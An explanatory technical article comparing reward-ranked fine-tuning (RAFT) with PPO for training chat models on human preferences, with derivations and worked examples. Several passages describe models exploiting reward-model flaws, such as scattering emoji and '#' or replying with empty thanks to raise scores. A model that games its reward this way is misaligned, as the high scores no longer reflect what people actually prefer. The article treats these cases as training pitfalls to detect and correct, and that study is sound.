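# Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) as a simpler substitute for PPO in training chat models with open tools

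## How chat models are trained on human preferences, and why PPO was hard to run

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) is a method for training a language model to give answers that people prefer. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a second model scores them, and developers train the first model to reproduce the best-scoring ones. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology proposed the method in April 2023 and added it to LMFlow, its open toolkit for fine-tuning language models. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler substitute for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that most published work on human feedback used at the time. Whether it is a good substitute depends on what PPO does in training a chat model and why people wanted to replace it.

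### Three stages of training

A pretrained language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the internet. Following an instruction helpfully is a different task, and in 2022 and 2023 developers trained models to do it in three stages. The standard account is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

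They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Hired labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and training made the model more likely to produce those answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already described a weakness of SFT, which is that its objective does not distinguish a made-up fact from an unlucky choice among synonyms.

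So the OpenAI team also had labelers rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single score for any prompt and answer. In the last stage, the SFT model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the SFT model to raise its scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

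### What a reward score means

The link between scores and human choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, it sets the probability that a person prefers $A$ at

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 people in 100 would pick $A$. A difference of 3 gives 95 in 100, and equal scores give an even split. Training minimises the loss

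$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one. If the labeler did pick $A$, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler picked $B$, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1, as Lambert explains when deriving the loss in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers set it by hand. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labelers' own answers averaged zero. Dong and colleagues trained two reward models of different sizes on the same comparisons, and had to subtract 4.82 from one model's scores and 14.4 from the other's to bring the starting model's reward to about zero.

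The same reasoning applies to each prompt separately. Every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer about tax law, but not to the answers about cookery, would not change the loss. If a recipe scores higher than a piece of tax advice, the difference may reflect something real, since a network tends to carry over what it has learned from one prompt to the next, but nothing in the human data guarantees it. Any method that ranks answers across different prompts relies on such differences.

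Even among responses to the same prompt, the score is only a rough stand-in for human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into groups and found that reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they weren't trained on about 70% of the time. This was close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with one another, about 73%.

### One step of PPO

PPO usually uses four networks. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes the most common setup, in which two of them start as copies of the other two.

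| Network | Starts as | Job in each step | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model being trained | the SFT model | writes the answers | yes |
| Reference model | the SFT model | shows how far the trained model has drifted | no |
| Reward model | trained on comparisons | scores finished answers | no |
| Critic | the reward model | predicts the reward still to come | yes |

A step begins with a batch of prompts. The model being trained writes an answer to each, and the reward model scores the finished answers. The reference model then computes how likely it would have been to write the same text, and PPO subtracts a penalty for the discrepancy:

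$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the trained model is 55 times as likely as the reference to write some answer, the logarithm is about 4, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the answer loses 0.4 points. The penalty is called the KL penalty because the average of the logarithm over the trained model's answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues used it to keep the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. When answers move far from those, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called reward over-optimisation.

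PPO uses a critic to estimate which parts of an answer raised or lowered its reward. The reward model gives only one score, at the end of an answer that may run to hundreds of tokens. At each token, the critic predicts the reward still to come, and PPO compares that prediction with what happened. If the critic predicted 1.2 and the answer went on to receive 2.0, the tokens in between get credit. This difference is called the advantage. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction in the favoured direction (20% in the PPO runs of Dong and colleagues), moving it further in that step brings no additional gain. PPO also trains the critic to reduce its prediction errors. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

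### Why small teams struggled with it

Each of these parts can go wrong, and in early 2023 a team outside the big laboratories had little to copy from. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) at Fudan University and ByteDance described repeated failed runs and a cost of trial and error high enough to keep researchers from attempting the RLHF stage at all. They blamed the single reward at the end of each response, the difficulty of exploring a space of words, and PPO's sensitivity to its many settings. These include the learning rate, the strength of the KL penalty, the limit on each update, the number of passes over each batch, and a parameter for how far to trust the critic over the actual rewards. They also cited earlier research on PPO outside language, which had traced much of its reported gain to small choices in the code that papers seldom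 discuss.

A failing run could also be hard to spot. Zheng and colleagues found that reward and loss were poor indicators of whether training was stable. They advised watching the length of the answers, their perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model) and how far the trained model had drifted from the SFT model.

PPO was also demanding on hardware. In *RRHF*, an April 2023 paper from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues objected that PPO has to store four models at once and needs an elaborate training platform as the models grow. The count varies because the critic can be a small extra output on another network, and an early version of the RAFT paper left out the critic and counted only three models. *Efficient RLHF* left out PPO with full fine-tuning, in which every parameter of the model changes, because of its "extreme cost". At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues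 used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly to save computation and partly because training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which made the larger model a poor starting point for a critic.

PPO's problems may have been fixable. Zheng and colleagues responded to them with PPO-max, a more carefully constrained version, which they ran on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and they released the code. PPO's critic is also useful, because a method that drops it needs another source of stability. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reported that related reinforcement learning methods without a critic were less stable than PPO in its experiments.

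### Best-of-K, and the idea of imitating it

A much simpler way to use a reward model is to draw K answers to the user's prompt, score them all, and show the user the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-K, best-of-N or rejection sampling, requires no training beyond the reward model itself.

Best-of-n sampling works surprisingly well. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built *WebGPT*, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a text-based web browser, and compared best-of-64 with PPO using the same reward model. Human judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to the supervised model's 68% of the time, and the PPO-trained model's answers to the supervised model's 58% of the time. Combining the two methods improved little on best-of-64 alone.

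The setting somewhat favours best-of-K. Sixty-four attempts let the system visit many more websites and choose with hindsight, an advantage that a chat model without a browser would not have, and they use far more computation per question. But Nakano and colleagues also offered an explanation that applies to any chat model, which is that best-of-K, unlike PPO, needs no tuning. Best-of-K can still over-optimise. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that a larger K raises both the score and the risk of picking answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

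The main obstacle is compute. The model must write K answers to every request, so at K = 64 a service with a million requests a day would write and score 64 million answers and discard 63 million of them. Nakano and colleagues found a modest amount of sampling worth the compute: 4 answers for their smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest.

A developer can do this extra sampling once, during training. The developer draws K answers to each training prompt, keeps the best one, and fine-tunes the model to imitate these best answers. For the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's last stage, K = 64 would require about two million answers. After that, the model writes one answer per request, and if the imitation succeeds, that answer resembles one that best-of-64 would have picked. The developer can then repeat the process, starting from the improved model.

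This pattern predates chat models. Board-game researchers call it expert iteration. A slow search finds better moves than the network would choose on its own, the network learns to imitate them, and the next search uses the improved network. For a chat model, best-of-K replaces the search. Lambert's course now teaches this kind of training as a natural step before full reinforcement learning.

In April 2023, two groups applied the idea to RLHF within days of each other, and both said they aimed to avoid PPO. In RRHF, Yuan and colleagues trained the model on the best-scoring answer and added a term that pushes it to rank the other answers as the reward model does. The answers could come from any source, including ChatGPT and human writers. Dong and colleagues, who described RRHF as independent work, drew mainly on the trained model's own answers and used only the best of them. In a human evaluation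 by Yuan and colleagues, RRHF won 28 comparisons against PPO, tied 52 and lost 20. This early result was encouraging but not decisive, and the PPO settings came mostly from an open library.

For RAFT, Dong and colleagues made four claims against PPO:

1. Training is more stable, because the model learns from concrete examples, as in SFT, and not by trial and error.
2. It needs less memory, because sampling, scoring and fine-tuning can run separately and the models need not all be loaded together.
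3. It is simpler, with few settings to adjust, and a team that can run SFT on a model can run RAFT on it.
4. The resulting answers are as good or better, with a better balance between a high reward and fluent text.

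## How reward-ranked fine-tuning works, step by step

Dong and colleagues released the first version of RAFT in April 2023 and a revised version in December 2023. In the revision, they kept the fine-tuning step but changed how they picked the best answers. For a chat model, this selection matters a good deal because it determines which prompts the model learns from.

### One round of the December version

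Training usually begins with an SFT model. Each round then has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of $b$ prompts and have the current model write $K$ answers to each.
2. Score every answer with the reward model, and for each prompt keep only the highest-scoring answer.
3. Fine-tune the current model on the $b$ pairs of prompt and answer that remain.

If $y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,K}$ are the answers to prompt $x_i$, the ranking step picks

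$$y_i^{*} = \arg\max_{1 \le j \le K} r(x_i, y_{i,j}),$$

and the fine-tuning step minimises

$$L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{b} \sum_{t} \log p_w\big(y^{*}_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y^{*}_{i,<t}\big).$$

Here $w$ denotes the model's parameters and $t$ indexes the tokens of the answer. This is the ordinary SFT loss, computed on the model's own best answers instead of answers written by hired labelers. The next round starts from the resulting model, with new prompts and fresh answers. The developer repeats the cycle until the average reward stops rising.

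In their chat experiments, Dong and colleagues used batches of 2,048 prompts and trained on the selected pairs twice per round. At K = 32, the model therefore generates 65,536 answers per round and is trained on 2,048 of them.

RAFT uses the reward only to choose which answers enter the training set. The reward does not appear in the loss, so an answer that beat the runner-up by 0.01 counts as much as one that won by 3 points. The 31 losing answers have no direct effect on training. PPO directly lowers the probability of tokens in a bad answer, while under RAFT a bad answer becomes less likely only because training raises the probability of the selected answers and all the probabilities must add up to one.

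One advantage of ignoring the size of the reward is that the reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect RAFT. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, or doubling them, doesn't change which response scores highest.

The procedure also produces a dataset that people can read after ranking and before fine-tuning. This helped in one early run, when the reward model favoured answers containing emoji and the # sign, and the trained model soon began scattering both at random through its text. Dong and colleagues noticed because the selected answers became much less varied, and they fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected answers before fine-tuning. A team running PPO could also inspect samples, but it would have to change the reward to get the same effect.

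### What the settings do

The December version has four main settings: the batch size $b$, the number of answers $K$, the sampling temperature, and an optional coefficient $\beta$ that penalises drift from the starting model. It also has the usual settings of supervised training, such as the learning rate.

The batch size determines how often the model generates new answers to train on. With a large batch, the model trains for a long time on answers from an older version of itself, while a small batch makes it switch constantly between generating and training.

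A larger $K$ makes the selection stricter and gives the model more chances to produce a good answer. If only one answer in 100 to a difficult prompt is good, 8 attempts include a good one about 8% of the time, and 32 attempts about 28% of the time. If good answers are much rarer than that, the model has none to learn from and training can get stuck at the start, which is why Dong and colleagues recommend a stage of SFT first. The gains shrink as $K$ grows. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) tested a close relative of RAFT and found that choosing between two answers was considerably better than using a single unselected one, but that the benefit levelled off at about 16 answers.

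Temperature controls how much the $K$ answers differ. At temperature 1, the model samples each token with the probability it assigns. Lower temperatures make likely tokens even more likely. If the model picks one of two tokens 80% of the time at temperature 1, it picks that token about 88% of the time at 0.7. When the temperature is too low, the $K$ answers are nearly identical, so ranking them by reward makes little difference, and when it is too high, more of them are incoherent. Dong and colleagues used 0.7 in their April experiments and temperatures up to 1 later.

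Training until the reward stops rising may be slightly too long. Dong and colleagues advise stopping early because, when they trained against a weak reward model and checked the results with a stronger one, the stronger model's score tended to fall at around the point where the weak model's score levelled off.

### Penalising drift in the ranking

The April version had no KL penalty and relied on a small learning rate and early stopping to keep the model near its starting point. In the December version, Dong and colleagues added an option to rank answers by the same adjusted reward that PPO uses, $r - \beta \log (p/p_0)$, where $p$ is the current model and $p_0$ is the starting model. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the penalty.

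Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B. A has a reward of 2.0 and a log probability ratio of 12, so the current model is far more likely to write it than the starting model was. B has a reward of 1.8 and a log ratio of 3. Ranking by reward alone would select A. Subtracting $\beta$ times the log ratio, with $\beta = 0.1$, gives adjusted rewards of 0.8 for A and 1.5 for B, so the model trains on B. With $\beta = 0.01$, the adjusted rewards are 1.88 and 1.77, so the model trains on A.

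The penalty has less effect in RAFT than in PPO, where a large enough penalty makes the model less likely to repeat an answer. In RAFT it can only change which of the $K$ answers is selected. If all 32 answers to a prompt have drifted a long way, the model still trains on one of them, and the loss has no term that keeps it close to the starting model. The penalty has no effect in the first round, because the current model and the starting model are identical and every logarithm is zero. Unlike plain RAFT, the penalized version requires the developer to run the starting model on the sampled answers. It also makes the scale of the reward matter again, since doubling all the scores has the same effect on the ranking as halving $\beta$.

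### The April version and pooled ranking

In the April version of the method, the model wrote one answer to each prompt. The developer ranked all the prompt-answer pairs in the batch by score and kept the top $1/K$, regardless of prompt. In the movie-review experiment, the batch held 1,280 prompts and the developer kept a fifth of the pairs, so the model trained on 256 pairs per round. Dong and colleagues call this global ranking and the later method local ranking, though "pooled" and "per-prompt" are clearer names.

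They explained the change in an appendix, writing that "the comparison across different prompts is meaningless" because a reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. That is probably too strong, but the April version had only one answer per prompt, so it could compare scores only across prompts. Those scores showed which prompts had high-scoring answers, but not which of two answers to the same prompt was better.

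Pooled ranking made more sense for the tasks in the April paper. In one, the model continued movie reviews and was rewarded using a classifier of positive sentiment. In another, it continued snippets of web text and was rewarded using a classifier of toxic language. Neither reward was built by comparing answers to the same prompt, and a score for positive sentiment means roughly the same thing for every review. Dong and colleagues still consider pooled ranking applicable in such cases, and more sample-efficient. It requires only one answer per prompt and gives the highest average reward possible for the number of pairs kept from a batch.

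Even with a sentiment classifier, pooled ranking tends to select pairs whose prompts were already favourable, because a review that opens with praise is easy to continue positively. This bias matters little if every prompt calls for the same behaviour, as these did, but it matters a great deal if different prompts call for different behaviour.

LMFlow's code offers both pooled and per-prompt ranking. Its documentation lists two selection functions whose names and defaults match these options: "top", with a default fraction of 0.2, and "local", with a default of eight answers per prompt.

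### A worked example

Suppose a batch has three prompts and the model writes four answers to each. One prompt asks for help with something harmful. The scores below are invented.

| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make tomato soup? | 2.1 | 0.9 | **2.6** | 1.4 | 1.75 |
| Why is the sky blue? | 1.2 | **2.3** | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.40 |
| How can I read my neighbour's email? | −3.1 | −2.4 | **−1.2** | −2.0 | −2.18 |

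For the email question, answer 1 gives full instructions, answer 2 gives some of them, answer 4 is vague but includes a hint, and answer 3 refuses and explains why. The reward model ranks the four answers correctly but gives them all low scores.

Per-prompt ranking keeps the pairs in bold: the best soup recipe, the best explanation of the sky, and the refusal. Their average reward is 1.23.

Pooled ranking also keeps three pairs, the top quarter of the twelve: the soup recipe at 2.6, the explanation at 2.3 and the other soup recipe at 2.1. The average reward is 2.33, more than a point higher, but the training data now has two soup recipes and no example of refusing, because no answer to the email question was kept. The April version, which draws one answer per prompt, would have the same problem, because any of the four answers to the email question would rank near the bottom of the batch.

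The refusal is arguably the most useful pair in the table. It scores 0.98 above the average answer to its prompt, a larger margin than either of the other winners has. The extra soup recipe scores only 0.35 above its own prompt's average. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that 87 people in 100 would prefer the refusal to the full instructions. There is no comparable evidence that anyone would prefer a soup recipe to a refusal, because no labeler compared the two.

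Real reward models do produce such gaps. Mukobi and colleagues scored the answers of Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned open model, on several sets of prompts. The average score was 0.07 on a set of mostly ordinary requests for help and −3.79 on a set with many inappropriate questions, with a standard deviation of about 2 points within each set. The best answer in the second set still scored 2.59, so on real data pooled ranking would reduce the number of harmful prompts without removing them all.

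The problem also arises without harmful prompts. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each, and keeps five prompt-answer pairs. Ranking all the pairs together selects two answers to one prompt and none to another, because the best answer to that other prompt scores 0.6 and the cut-off is 0.7.

Per-prompt ranking always keeps a response, even when every sample is bad. Without the refusal in the table, the vague answer with the hint would rank highest for the email question, at −2.0, and the model would train on it as a good example. A minimum score would exclude that answer, but using one threshold for all prompts requires comparing scores across prompts, which per-prompt ranking was meant to avoid. Drawing more samples or starting from an SFT model that already refuses some of the time is safer.

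### Close relatives

Lambert describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes RAFT, as one of the most widely used and least documented approaches to preference training, with no canonical implementation. The methods differ mainly in where the answers come from, how many the developer keeps, and how the loss uses them.

The smallest change is to keep the top $k$ answers per prompt. According to *Statistical rejection sampling improves preference optimization*, papers on RLHF usually mean either this or best-of-K by "rejection sampling", although the term means a different procedure in statistics. Keeping four answers out of 32 instead of one gives four times as many training pairs, with more variety, for the same amount of sampling, but it lowers the average reward. In the example above, keeping two answers per prompt would include the vague answer about the email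 as well as the refusal.

The RRHF method of Yuan and colleagues also uses the losing answers. It first measures how probable the model finds each answer $y_i$, as the average log-probability per token, $p_i$. It then adds a ranking term to the fine-tuning loss on the best answer:

$$L = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j) \;-\; \sum_t \log p_w\big(y^{*}_t \mid x,\, y^{*}_{<t}\big).$$

Suppose the model gives the worse of two answers an average log-probability of −1.2 and the better one −1.5. Because the worse answer scores higher, the pair adds the difference, 0.3, to the loss. Training lowers the probability of the worse answer and raises that of the better one until the order is right, and then the pair adds nothing. In most of the experiments, each prompt had six answers, four sampled from the starting model before training and two from the dataset.

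Yuan and colleagues argued that the ranking term is necessary and gives their method an advantage over RAFT. When they removed it, the average reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14, a larger change than the variation of about 0.04 they saw between repeated runs of a similar setup. However, they tested this in only one configuration, with a single batch of answers sampled in advance by beam search, which they describe as producing little variety. The result is some evidence that discarding lower-ranked answers wastes information, but it doesn't show how much RAFT would lose with 32 varied answers per prompt and fresh ones every round.

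SuperHF, from Mukobi and colleagues, puts the KL penalty into the training loss:

$$L = D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, p_w) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_w).$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the distribution of the selected answers, so the first term amounts to the usual fine-tuning loss. The second term grows as the trained model moves away from the starting model, so every update also pulls the model back towards the start, which RAFT's adjusted ranking does not do. With $\beta$ at zero, the model reached the highest rewards, but its answers became very similar. With $\beta$ at 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and the answers stayed almost as varied as the original model's.

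By default, SuperHF sets $\beta$ to 0.23, samples 16 answers to one prompt, trains on the best, and moves on to the next prompt with the updated model. Mukobi and colleagues present it as the first method to combine repeated rounds, a KL term and a reward model without expert demonstrations. They aren't quite right to list RAFT among the methods that use such demonstrations, because RAFT's April algorithm made expert answers optional and the movie-review runs didn't use them.

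The three methods also differ widely in how often they draw new samples. RRHF normally samples once before training, RAFT once per batch of prompts, and SuperHF at every prompt. Mukobi and colleagues found that the reward tended to fall as they collected more prompts before each update, which favours fresh samples. But when Yuan and colleagues resampled every 32 training steps, the reward jumped to 0.34, far above that of any other model they had trained, and the model began replying with friendly, empty thanks. A small KL penalty lowered the reward to −0.86 and restored sensible text. Fresher samples seem to help the model find both deserved and undeserved high scores, so a penalty on drift becomes more useful as a developer resamples more often.

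### Learning from a larger model's answers

RAFT can train on answers from sources other than the model being trained, because its supervised fine-tuning loss works on any text. PPO, by contrast, learns only from what its own model has just written. Dong and colleagues suggest using answers from sources such as human experts, GPT-4, and the same model with extra instructions or worked examples in its prompt.

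One test used GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model with 2.7 billion parameters, which started with an average reward of −1.23. Training it by RAFT on its own answers raised the average to 0.210, while training it on selected answers from LLaMA-7B, a larger and better model from Meta, raised it to 0.739. Its own answers thus produced nearly three quarters of the gain that LLaMA-7B's did, a difference of about half a point. These scores come from the reward model and don't show that people would notice the difference. The result fits the method, since a model that can only imitate the best of its own attempts depends on how good those attempts are.

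## What the mathematics says the method optimises

Dong and colleagues state that RAFT has the same goal as PPO, which is to maximise average reward minus an optional penalty for drifting from the starting model. In RAFT, however, the reward only determines which answers are used for fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning loss does not contain this objective. The loss instead pulls the model towards the distribution of the chosen answers. For per-prompt ranking, this distribution can be derived in a few lines of algebra, and its form is close to that of PPO's target.

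### The target of one round

For a single prompt, $F(s)$ is the probability that one answer from the current model scores at most $s$. The best of $K$ independent answers scores at most $s$ only if all $K$ of them do, which has probability $F(s)^K$. With K = 8, the best answer comes from the bottom half of the model's score distribution once in 256 tries, and from the top tenth 57% of the time. With K = 32, it comes from the top tenth 97% of the time.

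The probability of each individual answer follows in the same way. Write $F(y)$ for the share of the model's answers that score no higher than $y$, and suppose that different answers never tie and that no answer is likely enough to come up twice. Then

$$p_K(y) = K\,F(y)^{K-1}\,p(y),$$

where $p$ is the current model and $p_K$ the distribution of winners. The multiplier depends only on the answer's rank. For K = 8, the top answer becomes 8 times as likely and the median answer 16 times less likely. No answer can gain more than a factor of $K$, so something that the model writes once in a million attempts would appear at most 32 times in a million after a perfect round of best-of-32.

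The KL divergence between the two distributions measures how far the round asks the model to move. If $y$ comes from $p$, its rank $u = F(y)$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_K \,\|\, p) = \int_0^1 K u^{K-1} \ln\!\big(K u^{K-1}\big)\,du = \ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

The formula gives 1.20 nats for K = 8 and 2.50 for K = 32. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound, not the exact value many earlier papers had taken it to be. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. However large $K$ is, the winner's distribution can at most concentrate on the better answer, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model.

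The formula becomes exact in the limit where no answer repeats. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2K(K-1)\delta$. For K = 32 and $\delta$ of one in 100,000, the error is below 0.02 nats, and a chat answer of a hundred tokens usually has a probability far below this $\delta$. Beirami and colleagues found that the formula's value was clearly too high at about 20 samples for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model repeats itself.

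### A KL penalty without a KL term

The best possible result of PPO's objective, if a model could represent any distribution, is

$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

The distribution of winners has the same shape, because $F^{K-1}$ equals $e^{(K-1)\ln F}$. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on training models to imitate best-of-N, therefore describes best-of-K as the solution to a KL-penalised reward problem with reward $\ln F(y)$ and penalty coefficient $1/(K-1)$. The coefficient is 0.14 for K = 8 and 0.03 for K = 32. Raising $K$ in effect weakens a KL penalty, even when the RAFT settings contain none.

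Because this reward is logarithmic, moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd adds as much (ln 2) as moving from the median to the very top. One round therefore does more to remove bad answers than to find exceptional ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-K less vulnerable to flaws in the reward model.

Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, extend the result to a family of selection rules that they call GRAFT, which includes RAFT. Let $a(y)$ be the probability that answer $y$ survives selection, averaged over the other answers it might compete with. The survivors then have a distribution proportional to $p(y)\,a(y)$, which can be rewritten as $p(y)\,e^{\ln a(y)}$. That is again the solution to a KL-penalised problem, with $\ln a(y)$ as the reshaped reward divided by the penalty coefficient. For one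 winner out of $K$, $a(y)$ is $F^{K-1}$, in agreement with Sessa and colleagues. (The paper's text gives the exponent as $K$ at one point, but its general formula yields $K-1$.)

By the same formula, selection is much less strict when the developer keeps several answers. With four samples, a median answer has a 1 in 8 chance of being kept if the developer keeps only the best, and a 1 in 2 chance if the developer keeps the best two.

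The GRAFT result is most useful for image generators, the paper's subject, because the probability of a finished image is too hard to compute for a direct KL penalty to be practical. For chat models, the result mainly helps interpret the method. A poor selection rule would also solve some KL-penalised problem, so this property alone is no reason to choose best-of-K. A better reason is its high win rate relative to its KL divergence from the original model. The reward model scores the best of K answers above a fresh answer from the same model at most $K/(K+1)$ of the time, or 89% for K = 8. In the small worked examples of Beirami and colleagues, almost no distribution with the same KL divergence has a higher win rate.

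### What repetition does

If the model learned the winners' distribution perfectly, the next round would start from $F^K$ and produce $(F^K)^K$. After $T$ rounds, the scores would have the distribution $F^{K^T}$, the same as picking the best of $K^T$ samples from the starting model.

| Perfect rounds | Equivalent to | Highest win rate against the starting model | Highest KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
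| One, K = 8 | best-of-8 | 88.9% | 1.20 |
| One, K = 32 | best-of-32 | 97.0% | 2.50 |
| Two, K = 8 | best-of-64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| Three, K = 8 | best-of-512 | 99.8% | 5.24 |

By the third round the win rate can barely rise further, while the permitted drift still rises by about 2 nats a round. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated rounds converge to a model that gives only the answers with the highest possible reward, in the proportions the starting model gave them. If no answers tie for the highest reward, the model gives one answer per prompt, which is also the solution that Dong and colleagues derive for maximising reward with no penalty. It would give only that answer even if the answer got the top score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

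Selection approaches the limit more slowly when the judge sometimes picks a worse answer. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies repeated training on answers that people pick according to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the better answer usually wins. With very many candidates per choice, $t$ rounds give the optimum of the standard RLHF objective with a coefficient of $1/t$. After ten rounds that coefficient is 0.1, while strict best-of-8 would have a coefficient of about one in a billion, though for an objective with $\ln F$ in place of the reward.

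Developers can stop training early or pull the model back toward its starting point. In the analysis of Yang and colleagues, mixing the reference model into every round makes the model converge to a distribution that still gives some probability to lower-scoring answers. Ferbach and colleagues show that adding a fixed share of original data keeps the KL divergence bounded.

RAFT has an optional penalty, which ranks answers by $r - \beta \ln(p/p_0)$. If the model reached PPO's ideal distribution for the same $\beta$, this adjusted reward would be equal for every answer. All $K$ candidates would tie, the choice among them would be random, and the model would not change. The penalised version of RAFT can therefore stay at the distribution PPO aims for, but this point is unstable under perfect learning. Ranking ignores the size of differences, so if an answer became slightly too rare, the next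 round could multiply its probability by up to $K$ and overshoot. Small training steps would reduce this effect.

### Larger K or more rounds

Dong and colleagues give a bound on what a larger $K$ can add. If all rewards lie in a range of width $B$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{best of } K\big] \le \mathbb{E}[r] + \sqrt{\frac{B^2}{2}\ln K}.$$

Going from 8 answers to 32 quadruples the sampling but raises the last term by only 29%. The bound is too loose to limit the gain at the values of K that Dong and colleagues used, because the last term is already 1.02 times $B$ at K = 8, and no gain can exceed the whole range. Still, the bound has roughly the right shape as K grows. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 8 answers is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 32 is 2.07 above, and the best of 64 is 2.34 above.

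Repeating small rounds seems to raise the reward much more efficiently than running one large round. Suppose a developer can generate 24 answers per prompt in total. One round of 24 gives best-of-24. If the model learns perfectly in each round, three rounds of 8 give best-of-512, and twelve rounds of 2 give best-of-4,096. Sessa and colleagues follow this logic and suggest a $K$ as low as 2, repeated many times. Dong and colleagues cite the slow growth with $K$ as their reason for iterating, but they still advise using the largest $K$ that the hardware allows. The two recommendations differ because the calculation assumes perfect learning, while every real round adds errors.

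### Why real runs fall short

The real method falls far short of the ideal one. In one of Dong and colleagues' experiments, the starting model had an average reward of 0.77, and picking the best of 8 of its answers raised this to 2.48. After a full RAFT run with K = 8, the trained model scored 2.14, about 80% of the gain available from one perfect round. Such runs took 15 to 18 rounds, and 15 perfect rounds would have matched picking the best of 35 trillion answers from the starting model. With K = 32, the full run achieved about 57% of the gain available from one perfect round.

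Several causes are clear from the set-up. A batch of 2,048 prompts with 8 answers each contains 16,384 answers, so it will almost never include a one-in-a-billion answer, which perfect learning would make 8 times as likely every round. The formula $F^{K^T}$ also describes repeated selection on the same prompt, but fifteen batches contain only about 31,000 of the 82,000 available prompts. Most prompts therefore come up once or not at all, and the later gains depend on whether the model carries over what it learned from other prompts.

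The loss is another cause. Fine-tuning on winners minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(p_K \| p_w)$, where $p_w$ is the model in training. This loss heavily penalises the model for giving low probability to winning answers, but only weakly for still writing losing ones. A network that cannot match $p_K$ exactly will therefore tend to spread its probability over too many answers. In a summarisation experiment with N = 8, Sessa and colleagues found that this loss raised the rank of the model's answers noticeably less than the reverse divergence or an equal mix of the two. Training on a finite set of winners can also lead to overfitting, as *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes of rejection-sampling fine-tuning in general.

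The method reduces the variety of answers it depends on. Ferbach and colleagues prove that in their setting each round raises the average of $e^r$ by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the guaranteed increase shrinks as the answers become more alike.

The KL bound of 1.20 nats applies to the distribution of best-of-8 winners. A network that learns this distribution imperfectly can also move further than 1.20 nats from the model that generated the samples, in directions unrelated to reward.

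### RAFT as a policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods, including PPO, raise or lower the log-probability of each sampled answer according to a weight. RAFT fits the same pattern, with a weight of 1 for the highest-scoring answer and 0 for the rest. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which shares two lead authors with the original RAFT paper, uses this form to compare RAFT with competing methods.

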